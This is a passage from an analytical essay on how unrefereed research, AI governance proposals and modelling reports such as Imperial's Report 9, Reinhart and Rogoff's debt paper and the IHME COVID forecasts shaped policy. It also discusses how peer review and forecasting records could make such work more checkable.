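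It also accepts unrefereed sources. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) explains that the report's writers judge sources by their originality, their impact, and how openly they describe their methods, limitations and opposing views. This is sensible in a field where important results often appear first on arXiv, but it means that a preprint's finding can reach ministers in a government-backed report without any referee having examined the original work.

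| Publication | Reviewers | Who has the final say | Treatment of funders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Academies study | Outside experts whom the Academies choose, anonymous until release | Monitors and the Office of Peer Review | Sponsors see nothing until the review is complete |
| RAND report | Standards don't specify who chooses them | Standards don't specify | RAND names them |
| Brookings report | An internal policy covers review | The authors | Brookings vets them and names companies and governments |
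| CSET report | Reports often thank them by name | Funding policy doesn't specify | CSET lists donors, and staff with conflicts may have to withdraw |
| International AI Safety Report | Include a panel that governments and international bodies nominate | The expert writers | Governments commissioned the report |
| Coalition preprint | People whom the authors invite | The authors | Readers often see only the authors' affiliations |

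### How much papers change in review

Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing published scientific journal articles to their pre-print versions*, used software to compare the wording of many preprints from arXiv and the biology server bioRxiv with the journal articles they became. Most had changed very little.

In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (2022), Brierley and colleagues examined biomedical papers from the first months of COVID-19. The conclusions in the abstract changed distinctly between preprint and journal article in 17.2% of the papers about COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. Most of these changes didn't reverse or seriously alter the main conclusion. Carneiro and colleagues (2020) checked whether biomedical papers reported the details that readers need to assess a study, such as how the researchers chose their sample. Journal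 articles included about five percentage points more of these details than preprints.

Small changes could mean that the preprints were already good or that the referees missed their faults. An experiment at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, suggests that referees miss many errors. Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to 607 of the journal's reviewers. The average reviewer found 2.6 of them, or 29%. Short training courses made little difference.

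Several referees do better than one. If three referees each had a 29% chance of noticing an error, and noticed errors independently, the chance that at least one would catch it is

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 64%.

The true figure is probably lower, because referees with similar training tend to overlook the same errors. Even so, if a policy paper had one or two serious factual errors, reviewers would have a reasonable chance of catching at least one.

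The comparisons of preprints with published articles also leave out every paper that no journal accepted, so they would miss referees' most useful work if that work was rejecting bad papers. The comparisons cover scientific research, where a conclusion usually follows from data, so they give little indication of how referees would change a recommendation.

### "Managing extreme AI risks" before and after *Science*

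In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other well-known researchers posted a preprint on AI policy, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", with 25 authors.

| Subject | Preprint (October 2023) | *Science* (May 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- |
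| Consensus | The authors present a "short consensus paper" | The authors report a lack of consensus on how to manage extreme risks |
| Spending on safety | At least a third of AI research budgets at large companies and public funders | The same |
| Exceptionally capable future models | Governments should be ready to license development, pause it and require strong security | Governments should also be ready to halt deployment and limit how much these models do without supervision |
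| Proof of safety | No general duty on developers | Developers should make a "safety case", a structured argument that risks are acceptably low |
| Pace of regulation | Companies should commit to specific safety measures if their models reach dangerous capabilities | Governments should also adopt rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities |

The authors improved how they describe consensus. The 2023 wording referred to agreement among the authors, but a hurried reader could have taken it to mean agreement among AI researchers. The new title is also more accurate, since the paper concentrates on the most severe risks.

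The recommendations became more detailed and somewhat stricter. Licensing and the demand for a third of research budgets both remained, although no calculation could show that a third is better than a quarter. If referees objected to either, the authors evidently persuaded the editors to keep it. One would expect this if referees mostly test factual claims and clarity, and leave value judgements to the authors.

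The comparison can't show which changes came from review. *Science* keeps its referees' reports private, and the authors had seven months to change their minds. In that time Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes and President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The article was also a Policy Forum, *Science*'s format for policy commentary, which may not get the same refereeing as a research article.

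The delay had little practical effect because the authors had already posted the preprint. Officials could read it before the Bletchley summit, and the *Science* version came out the day before the next summit, in Seoul.

### How well experts judge research proposals

Peer review is only as good as the reviewers' judgement. Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton measured that judgement for AI safety research in *TASTE*, which Anthropic's Alignment Science blog published in August 2026. The task is to pick the research proposal that experts had labelled as better in each of 92 pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton estimated that humans would match the experts' labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

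A score of 77% is well above chance but leaves plenty of room for bad luck. Suppose that each reviewer picks the better proposal 77% of the time, independently of the others. Two reviewers would then agree with each other in

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65%

of cases. With three reviewers, the majority would be right about 87% of the time, but all three would agree on fewer than half of the pairs. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore weak evidence that one proposal is better than another, while a panel of three is considerably more reliable.

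Real reviewers may agree less than this. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students who had reviewed for conferences compared proposals from an AI model with proposals based on published papers. Three students judged each of 60 pairs, choosing one proposal or a tie. All three agreed in only 5–12% of cases, depending on the criterion, and random choices would have agreed 11% of the time. The students may have disagreed because the proposals were about equally good, since the majority verdicts were 25 wins for each side and 10 ties.

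Conference referees also disagree about which papers to accept. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if they ran the process again. The committees agreed more often on which papers to reject, partly because most papers are rejected.

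AI models can't yet replace human reviewers for this purpose. The best model in *TASTE* matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. A related paper, *rTaste* (2026), tests AI systems' judgement of early-stage research and cites two more tests from the same year, SoundnessBench and TasteVal.

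These studies asked people to compare the quality of research or predict which was more promising. A reviewer of a policy paper would often have an easier task, such as checking whether a law requires what the authors claim. Judging whether licensing would work is probably harder than comparing two experiments, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

### When reviewed institutions get things wrong

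In September 2011, RAND published a study of crime near medical marijuana shops in Los Angeles. Its researchers compared crime in the ten days before a city ordinance took effect with crime in the ten days after, when some shops had closed. They found 59% more crime within 0.3 miles of a closed shop than near an open one, with a large margin of error, and suggested that the shops' guards and cameras might deter crime.

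RAND retracted a study of marijuana clinics and crime in Los Angeles that had passed both internal and external peer review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rand retracts report on pot clinics and crime*. The researchers had used data from a website that they mistakenly thought included reports from the Los Angeles Police Department, so the study left out the crimes that the department had recorded.

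The city's lawyers, who were trying to close the shops, complained that the crime data were wrong. RAND took the study off its website, reviewed it again and retracted it about a month after its release. RAND (2011) called the episode "a rare failure of our peer review system" and promised a new analysis, but later dropped the plan.

A RAND vice president told the *Los Angeles Times* that she could recall only one other withdrawal in the previous decade. RAND was issuing about 300 reports a year, so that would be about two withdrawals in 3,000 reports. The low rate may mean that RAND's review usually works, or that few reports have readers with a strong reason to recheck the data.

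Still, RAND was better placed than a coalition of authors to handle the complaint, because its staff could reopen the analysis and it could withdraw the study. A person who finds an error in a preprint with 24 authors can email one of them, but no organisation is responsible for investigating.

Brookings had a different failure, involving a donor. In 2016 *The New York Times* reported that think tanks were promoting the interests of their corporate funders. One example was Lennar, a property company that had given Brookings $400,000. Brookings had named Lennar's redevelopment of part of San Francisco one of three "transformative investments" in the country.

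Brookings' president, Talbott (2016), replied to the newspaper point by point in *New York Times Allegations and Response*. He maintained that scholars had chosen the project on its merits, but conceded that a 2014 agreement with Lennar wrongly gave the impression that Brookings would publicly validate the project in return for money. He also conceded that scholars should have found an independent way to check their choice of projects, and that Brookings should have disclosed the funding at events. Brookings had tightened its rules in 2015, before the reporters showed it the documents they had obtained.

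Talbott was defending his own institution, so his admissions are more convincing than his denials. The admissions also show a limit of reviewing only the text, since a referee could have checked every fact about the San Francisco project without seeing the agreement with Lennar.

Talbott described the tension between independence and fundraising in the New Republic article *Brookings President*. Brookings staff refused to do work in which a donor supplies the answer and the researchers design a question to fit. They called it "Jeopardy Research", after the television quiz. But a donor can also affect what a think tank publishes by funding topics it likes, and review doesn't cover the reports that go unwritten for lack of funding.

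A think tank's managers also decide which donors to accept, and they can change their minds. Brookings took money from the government of Qatar but chose not to renew the funding in 2017. It ended its only Saudi government grant in 2018, after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

City lawyers exposed RAND's mistake because the study hurt their case, and journalists exposed Brookings' agreement with Lennar by reading internal documents. Preprints can attract the same kind of outside scrutiny, as the July 2023 paper did when Howard's essay appeared within days. But such critics choose which papers to examine, and most papers will never receive this scrutiny.

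### Proposals for better review

Authors could improve their papers by arranging reviews themselves. Bouchard (2026), in *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, suggests that research groups connected with effective altruism hire outside specialists as reviewers. The reviewers could start with the research proposal, when mistakes are easier to fix. This would suit coalition papers, which often have money and a deadline. But paid reviewers who want more work may be too lenient, so it would help if someone other than the authors chose them and the authors published the reviews.

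The position paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS already provide independent review, mostly by machine-learning researchers. They should be good at judging claims about compute thresholds, but are less likely to notice that an agency has no legal power to do what the authors recommend. Adding a lawyer or former regulator to each panel would help.

Open review would make the objections public. The biology journal *eLife* has worked this way since 2023. Its editors choose which preprints to send to referees, then publish their reports beside the paper with a short assessment of its importance and evidence. The editors no longer accept or reject papers after review. An official reading "Frontier AI Regulation" in this format could have seen Howard's objections and the authors' reply on the same page as the proposal. The main drawback is that junior researchers may hesitate to criticise famous authors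 in public, although referees can leave their reports unsigned.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write California's expert report on frontier AI, distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and reaching scientific consensus on what it means for policy. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available, but says there is no established process for reaching consensus. Coalition papers such as the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and the July 2023 paper make some progress on particular topics, he writes, but can't substitute for a large and open process.

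Bommasani wants NeurIPS to fill the gap, because it had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024 and has a strong reputation among scientists. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and institutions. The authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms or describe the competing views. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

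NeurIPS would begin with trials that need few resources. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year, a special track could invite surveys of expert opinion, and a public debate could include polls of researchers before and after. Bommasani suggests starting with two questions that have come up repeatedly in AI law: which evaluations are trustworthy, and which measurements should decide whether a rule covers a model. For instance, a NeurIPS group on compute thresholds could bring together Sara Hooker and Lennart Heim, who have argued opposite sides.

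Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside the scope of NeurIPS, or that they disagree too much to reach any consensus. He responds to the first objection that the conference already publishes work on policy. On the second, he points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people can agree on how to measure a risk before they agree on how large it is.

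Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies supply much of the conference's money and many of its attendees, and that people from industry help lead it. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for refereeing papers could manage this. Those rules may work for a referee who knows an author, but it is harder to ask a large part of the conference to step aside whenever the discussion turns to regulating their employers.

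Seeking consensus could also push the most worrying possibilities out of the text. Critics of the IPCC have argued that it favours outcomes scientists can quantify, and so tends to understate extreme ones. Bommasani notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A NeurIPS process might therefore produce a good statement on how to test a chatbot but very little on the dangers that prompted the 2023 papers.

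Speed is another difficulty, since the IPCC produced only six full assessments in its first 37 years. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, modeled partly on the IPCC. The panel's exact role was still unclear when Bommasani's paper went to press.

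## Unrefereed modelling reports that changed government decisions

Governments can't always wait for a journal or an expert panel, and they have sometimes acted on unrefereed research. Three well-known cases from outside AI give some idea of when that is reasonable: two projections of COVID-19 deaths from March 2020 and a 2010 paper on public debt. All three contained a calculation that others could eventually check, unlike most AI governance proposals.

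### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, when COVID-19 had killed 6,470 people worldwide, researchers at Imperial College London released *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), a 20-page report on how governments might slow the disease. The researchers adapted a simulation they had built to plan for pandemic flu. It creates an artificial population from census data and places people in households, schools and workplaces. Infected people can pass the virus to others in these places or in the wider community, and the program counts how many need a hospital bed or die. Researchers can then rerun it with schools closed, for example, or with sick people staying at home.

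Refereed journals had published the flu version, but the inputs for COVID-19 were new.

| Input | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People whom each case infects at the start | 2.4, with 2.0 to 2.6 as alternatives | Early growth of the outbreak in Wuhan |
| Infected people who die | 0.9%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.4% | Chinese cases, from another preprint |
| Infected people who need hospital | 4.4% | The same preprint |
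| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from Britain, China and Italy |
| Critical care patients who die | 50% | The opinion of clinical experts |

If neither governments nor the public did anything, the model predicted that 81% of people would catch the virus, and that about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. A reader could roughly check the British figure with a calculator. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so

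65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000 deaths.

The biggest uncertainty was the death rate. With everything else unchanged, the range of 0.4% to 1.4% would give about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues also called the scenario unlikely, because people would probably change their behaviour without being ordered to.

The comparison between strategies mattered more for the decision than the headline number did.

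| Strategy | Projected deaths in Great Britain | Peak demand for critical care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households and keep over-70s apart from others | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone and closed schools | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | Within capacity |

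Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. They estimated that distancing would have to be in force for at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, which could take 18 months or more. They did not weigh the economic or ethical consequences.

The Imperial team released Report 9 on the day Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid non-essential contact and travel. A week later he ordered most people to stay at home. The report is often credited or blamed for these decisions, but officials had known about the team's results before publication, and the government's scientific advisers were also considering work from other groups, including one at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. Officials describe the report on its government web page as the best assessment of the evidence at the time.

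New data also changed the advice in the final few days. After seeing what was happening in Italian and British hospitals, the team revised its estimate of demand for critical care to twice what earlier plans had assumed. The health service also became more certain of how many patients it could take. A referee who had started work in February would have been checking figures that were out of date by the time of the decision.

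The report also influenced US policy. President Trump's advisers pointed to the Imperial model when they explained why he was extending national distancing guidelines to 30 April. According to Aizenman's *5 Key Facts the White House Isn't Saying about Their COVID-19 Projections*, they left out five of the model's assumptions.

### Checking the Imperial code

The Imperial group did not release its code immediately, according to the University of Cambridge. When a reworked version came out, programmers complained about its quality. *Analyzing a COVID model*, a blog post by SciTools, which sells tools for checking code, reports 43 pieces of disused code and warns that the program might give different answers on different computers. These are good reasons to worry about maintaining the program, but they don't show that its answers were wrong.

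Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher who helps run CODECHECK, a service that reruns the code behind scientific papers, tested the public version of Imperial College's CovidSim. In a certificate dated 29 May, he confirmed that it reproduced the main findings of Report 9 (CODECHECK, 2020). He did not review the epidemiology. A few weeks later, a team in Edinburgh described its own reproduction in *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020).

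A program can reproduce its published numbers even if its inputs are poor, so Wouter Edeling, of the Dutch research institute CWI, and colleagues tested how changing the inputs affected the results. After discussions with the Imperial team, they selected 60 of the program's 940 inputs to vary, narrowed these to the 19 that seemed to matter most, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

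They measured relative uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. In the scenario with stricter controls, this averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.610 for projected deaths, so the program multiplied the uncertainty by

0.610 / 0.195 ≈ 3.1.

In the looser scenario it roughly doubled the uncertainty. Three inputs accounted for at least half of the variation in deaths: how long people take to become infectious, how soon sick people isolate, and how well distancing works. In March 2020 nobody knew how well distancing would work in Britain.

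Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The average across Edeling's runs was almost twice as high, and a few unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high. Even these runs clearly underpredicted Britain's actual deaths, partly because the epidemic had started earlier than the Imperial team assumed. The team's suppression scenarios were too optimistic, although many critics had accused it of exaggerating.

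The researchers could do this work only because Imperial had released the code. According to CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, the code for some other models in government briefings was not public.

The case for suppression is more reliable than the model's exact numbers. In the model, mitigation produced at least eight times as many critical care patients as hospitals could treat. Even if that estimate had been three times too high, hospitals would still have been overwhelmed. The model was much less reliable for decisions with less margin for error, such as exactly when to reopen schools. It also couldn't show whether the lives saved were worth the costs of suppression, because it didn't include those costs.

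### Reinhart and Rogoff on public debt

At the start of 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff circulated "Growth in a Time of Debt". A six-page version appeared that May in the *American Economic Review*'s conference proceedings. Rogoff (2013) acknowledges in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* that papers in those proceedings effectively had the status of working papers. A reader who saw only the journal's name could easily have assumed that referees had examined the paper closely.

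Reinhart and Rogoff sorted data on 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 by the size of each country's public debt. Average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% a year when debt was below 90% of national income, and −0.1% when it was above.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce this from the public data. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet, and they found three main problems:

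- **Missing years.** The calculation left out 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand. Debt was above 90% in all of those years, and growth was mostly good.
- **A spreadsheet error.** A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49. This dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries in the alphabet.
- **Weighting.** The calculation averaged each country's years and then gave every country equal weight. New Zealand's one remaining year, 1951, therefore counted as much as 19 years in Britain.

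Only seven countries were left above the 90% line. Their average growth rates were 2.9% in Greece, 2.4% in Ireland, 2.4% in Britain, 1.0% in Italy, 0.7% in Japan, −2.0% in the United States and −7.9% in New Zealand. The published figure is their simple average:

(2.9 + 2.4 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 2.0 − 7.9) / 7 ≈ −0.1%.

The New Zealand figure was copied wrongly and should have been −7.6%, but that error hardly matters. New Zealand's growth averaged 2.6% over all five of its high-debt years, and using that figure raises the seven-country average to 1.4%.

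Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average with different combinations of the problems. Their results show what fixing only one of them would have done.

| Correction to the published calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
| --- | --- |
| None | −0.1% |
| Fix the spreadsheet range | 0.3% |
| Restore the missing years | 1.4% |
| Give every year equal weight | 1.7% |
| All of these | 2.2% |

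Rogoff is right that the famous spreadsheet error had the smallest effect and the weighting had the largest. Giving each country equal weight is also defensible. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 similar years in Britain might not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand.

The missing years are harder to defend. Rogoff says he and Reinhart left them out because they still had doubts about the data. But they kept the American figures from the same period, when the US economy was shrinking after the war. The average could change by more than a percentage point depending on a few years of data from New Zealand, so it was too fragile to support a general rule about debt.

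The two economists preferred their median estimates, in which growth had fallen from 2.9% just below the debt threshold to 1.6% above it. After they corrected their own errors, it fell only to 2.5%. High debt was still associated with slightly slower growth, but no longer with a sharp drop. A later study of 105 countries also found no debt threshold common to all of them, as one of its authors explains in *We still don't know if austerity works* (The Conversation).

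### How far the debt paper drove austerity

Politicians used the paper to argue for cutting government spending. Paul Ryan, then chair of the US House Budget Committee, cited it as his only evidence on debt and growth in his 2013 budget plan. Britain's chancellor, George Osborne, and the European Commission's top economic official, Olli Rehn, also cited it often. Krugman (2013) suggested it may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any earlier economics paper.

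An article in Blouin News (2013) argued that politicians often cited the paper but that it had never mattered that much to policymakers. According to *Intellectual foundations of austerity show subsidence* in The Irish Times, the paper came out just after Greece's debt crisis began and suited officials who already wanted to move from stimulus to austerity. Both accounts can be true, because a paper can help officials defend a policy they would have chosen anyway.

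Osborne announced more spending cuts in June 2013, two months after Herndon and colleagues released their critique, which suggests that the 90% figure was not the main reason for his policy. Reinhart and Rogoff complained that people had often exaggerated or misrepresented their research (Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Debt, Growth and the Austerity Debate*). Their paper never used the word "austerity", and they had argued for writing off some European debts.

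The correction could have come much sooner. The economist Dean Baker asked Reinhart for the data in 2010 and got no reply. Rogoff later explained that Reinhart had found the email insulting, and that the two of them had posted their data that year. But the posted files didn't show which years the paper had used or how it had averaged them. A referee with only the text could not have found the spreadsheet error, though a good one might have asked how many countries and years the −0.1% figure was based on.

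### The IHME forecasts

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, released its COVID-19 forecasts on 26 March 2020 to help hospitals prepare. Its first model fitted a curve to deaths in places with earlier outbreaks, mainly Wuhan, to predict deaths in each American state. It didn't simulate how people infect each other. The model assumed that every state would tell people to stay at home by 2 April, according to Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*.

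IHME published precise-looking forecasts of American deaths, which it expected to peak at 2,271 on 15 April and to total 81,114 by August (*Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths*, Nautilus, 2020). Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, cited the model on 29 March, the day Trump announced he was extending the distancing guidelines. She said it closely matched the government's own projections, so it probably strengthened a decision that officials already had reasons to make.

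In April, Medical Xpress (2020) reported that researchers had found death rates outside the IHME model's 95% prediction intervals in 70% of states. Only about 5%, or two or three of the 50 states, would be expected to fall outside them. In *Critique of IHME Model for COVID-19 Projections*, written for Iowa's government, Perencevich and Sewell (2020) found the central estimate of 420 deaths in the state reasonable, but thought the model understated the risk of a worse outbreak.

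The forecasts also kept changing. Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist who worked with several of the IHME model's developers, called the model's use in policy a "travesty" in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epidemiologists question accuracy of IHME's COVID-19 projections*. The article says the model initially projected up to 240,000 deaths, about three times the figure in Nautilus, so even the initial projection was confusing to people following the news.

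The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defends IHME by arguing that people misread its work. He says the model projected what would happen under certain assumptions, and that by misreading it the public missed how bad the situation would be if those assumptions failed. This is partly fair, since many states reopened earlier than the model assumed. But IHME called its numbers "forecasts" on its own website. It forecast no deaths in July and August on the assumption that states would keep the virus from coming back. The statistician David Spiegelhalter called that assumption "huge and probably unrealistic" in SouthGATV's *An influential model projects coronavirus deaths will stop this summer*.

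In early May 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) changed its method to model transmission and raised its projection of US COVID-19 deaths to roughly 135,000. The United States passed 81,000 deaths that month and had about 150,000 by the start of August.

The model did little harm while it supported caution, because Imperial's model and the government's own figures also supported it. It became more dangerous when officials were deciding how soon to reopen. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reported that epidemiologists were warning officials not to base such decisions on it. An official who believed deaths would stop by July could easily have seen less reason to keep restrictions.

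### When it made sense to act on an unrefereed model

The three cases differ most in how quickly outsiders could find a mistake and in what it would have cost to wait.

| | Report 9 | Debt paper | IHME forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access for outsiders | No public code at first | Public data, but a private spreadsheet | Public forecasts that anyone could compare with deaths |
| Other estimates | Several British models | Studies from central banks and the IMF | Imperial's model and others |
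| Time until a serious outside check | About ten weeks | More than three years | About a month |
| Cost of waiting | Very high | Much lower | Very high |

Report 9's own inputs show why waiting was dangerous. Each case infected 2.4 other people, and the average time from one infection to the next was 6.5 days. Without new measures, a two-week delay for even a very quick review would have multiplied the number of new infections by about

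2.4^(14/6.5) ≈ 6.6.

Governments faced no similar emergency when they used the debt paper, so they had time to check it first. Britain and the United States could have waited a few months for somebody to examine the spreadsheet, and their budgets would have changed little in that time.

Rival models can help catch one team's mistakes, especially if their code is open. CODECHECK had certified the code for another British model by 9 April, seven weeks before it certified Imperial's. But models that use the same inputs can share a mistake. In March 2020 most teams relied on the same early data from China, so their agreement was better evidence that nobody had made a programming error than that the death rate was right.

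Frequent data can be as valuable as open code for checking a model. Outsiders could see that IHME's intervals were too narrow by comparing them with each day's new death counts, without reading its code. The debt paper was harder to check this way, because a country with debt above 90% of GDP might grow slowly for many reasons, and a few more years of data would have settled very little.

An official has a good case for acting on an unrefereed model when delay is dangerous, separate models support the same choice, and new data will reveal a mistake in time to correct it. The choice should also hold even if the model contains a large error, as the choice between mitigation and suppression did. Even in an emergency, officials can ask for the code and data on the first day and give them to another team while they act.

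### AI proposals with nothing to rerun

Most AI governance proposals don't contain a model that could meet these conditions. "Frontier AI Regulation" (July 2023) includes scaling laws and cost estimates that can be checked, but its case for licensing isn't calculated from them. Unlike Report 9, which had a table of projected deaths under each policy, the paper doesn't estimate how many serious incidents would occur with licences, with reporting duties alone, or with no new rules.

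The proposal has no spreadsheet in which a student could find a missing row, so it is less open to embarrassing discoveries than the debt paper was, but also harder to correct. Eglen could say ten weeks after Report 9 that its numbers were reproducible. Nobody can rerun the recommendation in the July 2023 paper, although more than three years later people can say that some of its premises look better or worse.

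The proposals have many critics, but critics don't necessarily offer rival models. Jeremy Howard and Markus Anderljung disagreed about whether licensing would make the world safer, but neither estimated how much safer or more dangerous it would be, so an official can't average their answers or wait to see whose was closer.

The harm from delay is also much less certain with AI than it was with Covid-19. In March 2020 officials could see deaths rising, whereas one of the main disputes about AI is how quickly the danger is growing. Whether a month of review seems risky depends on whether someone thinks a catastrophic model could arrive next year or is decades away.

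Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper used a 90% threshold because that was the boundary of its highest data group. Rogoff compares it to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, since nobody thinks a crash is unlikely at 54 and nearly certain at 56. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations similarly began as an example, which legislators then wrote into law. Such a threshold can be a sensible rule even though the exact number is arbitrary, but it is a mistake to cite the number as evidence that danger begins there.

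Requirements to report test results and incidents would produce some of the missing data. Such reports are the closest equivalent in AI policy to daily death counts.

### AI estimates that people can check

Some unrefereed work on AI does make predictions that can fail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a "time horizon" for each model and posts the results on its website. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which has the form

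*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person and *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If *b* is 1, for example, it is a quarter of *h*.

Other people can forecast this number and later check whether they were right. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, joined a panel that did so in August 2025, as he describes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

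The AI Futures Project risked being proved wrong in *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years, by including dated figures that readers could compare with events. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd cites the project's own count, which found that events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

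That overall score is less solid than the revenue comparison. One of its measures is how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors said the team had changed its mind about the starting value after publication, which affected the score. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, has also evaluated his own 2021 predictions for 2026 in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Few policy writers do this, but a score from someone else would be more convincing.

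Todd scored many forecasters over 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, including superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. Company leaders were a little too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
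| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

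Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. He attributes this partly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last.

Forecasts for a single year look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median predictions with results at the end of 2025. On the FrontierMath benchmark, the median prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one big miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. This error matters because cyberattacks are among the dangers that governments most want to anticipate.

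The errors in these records were mostly in the same direction, which gives officials some reason to act sooner than the typical forecast would suggest, but the records don't show how much harm to expect. Todd notes that forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly predicted little effect on GDP and overall employment by now. Much better test scores haven't yet brought equally large changes in the economy, and the link between test scores and catastrophes could be just as weak.

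That link would be easier to test if governance proposals included predictions. A paper that recommends a compute threshold could include a forecast of the shares of models just above and just below it that will fail a particular test for dangerous capabilities within two years. If the two shares turned out to be the same, the government would know that it had set the threshold in the wrong place.
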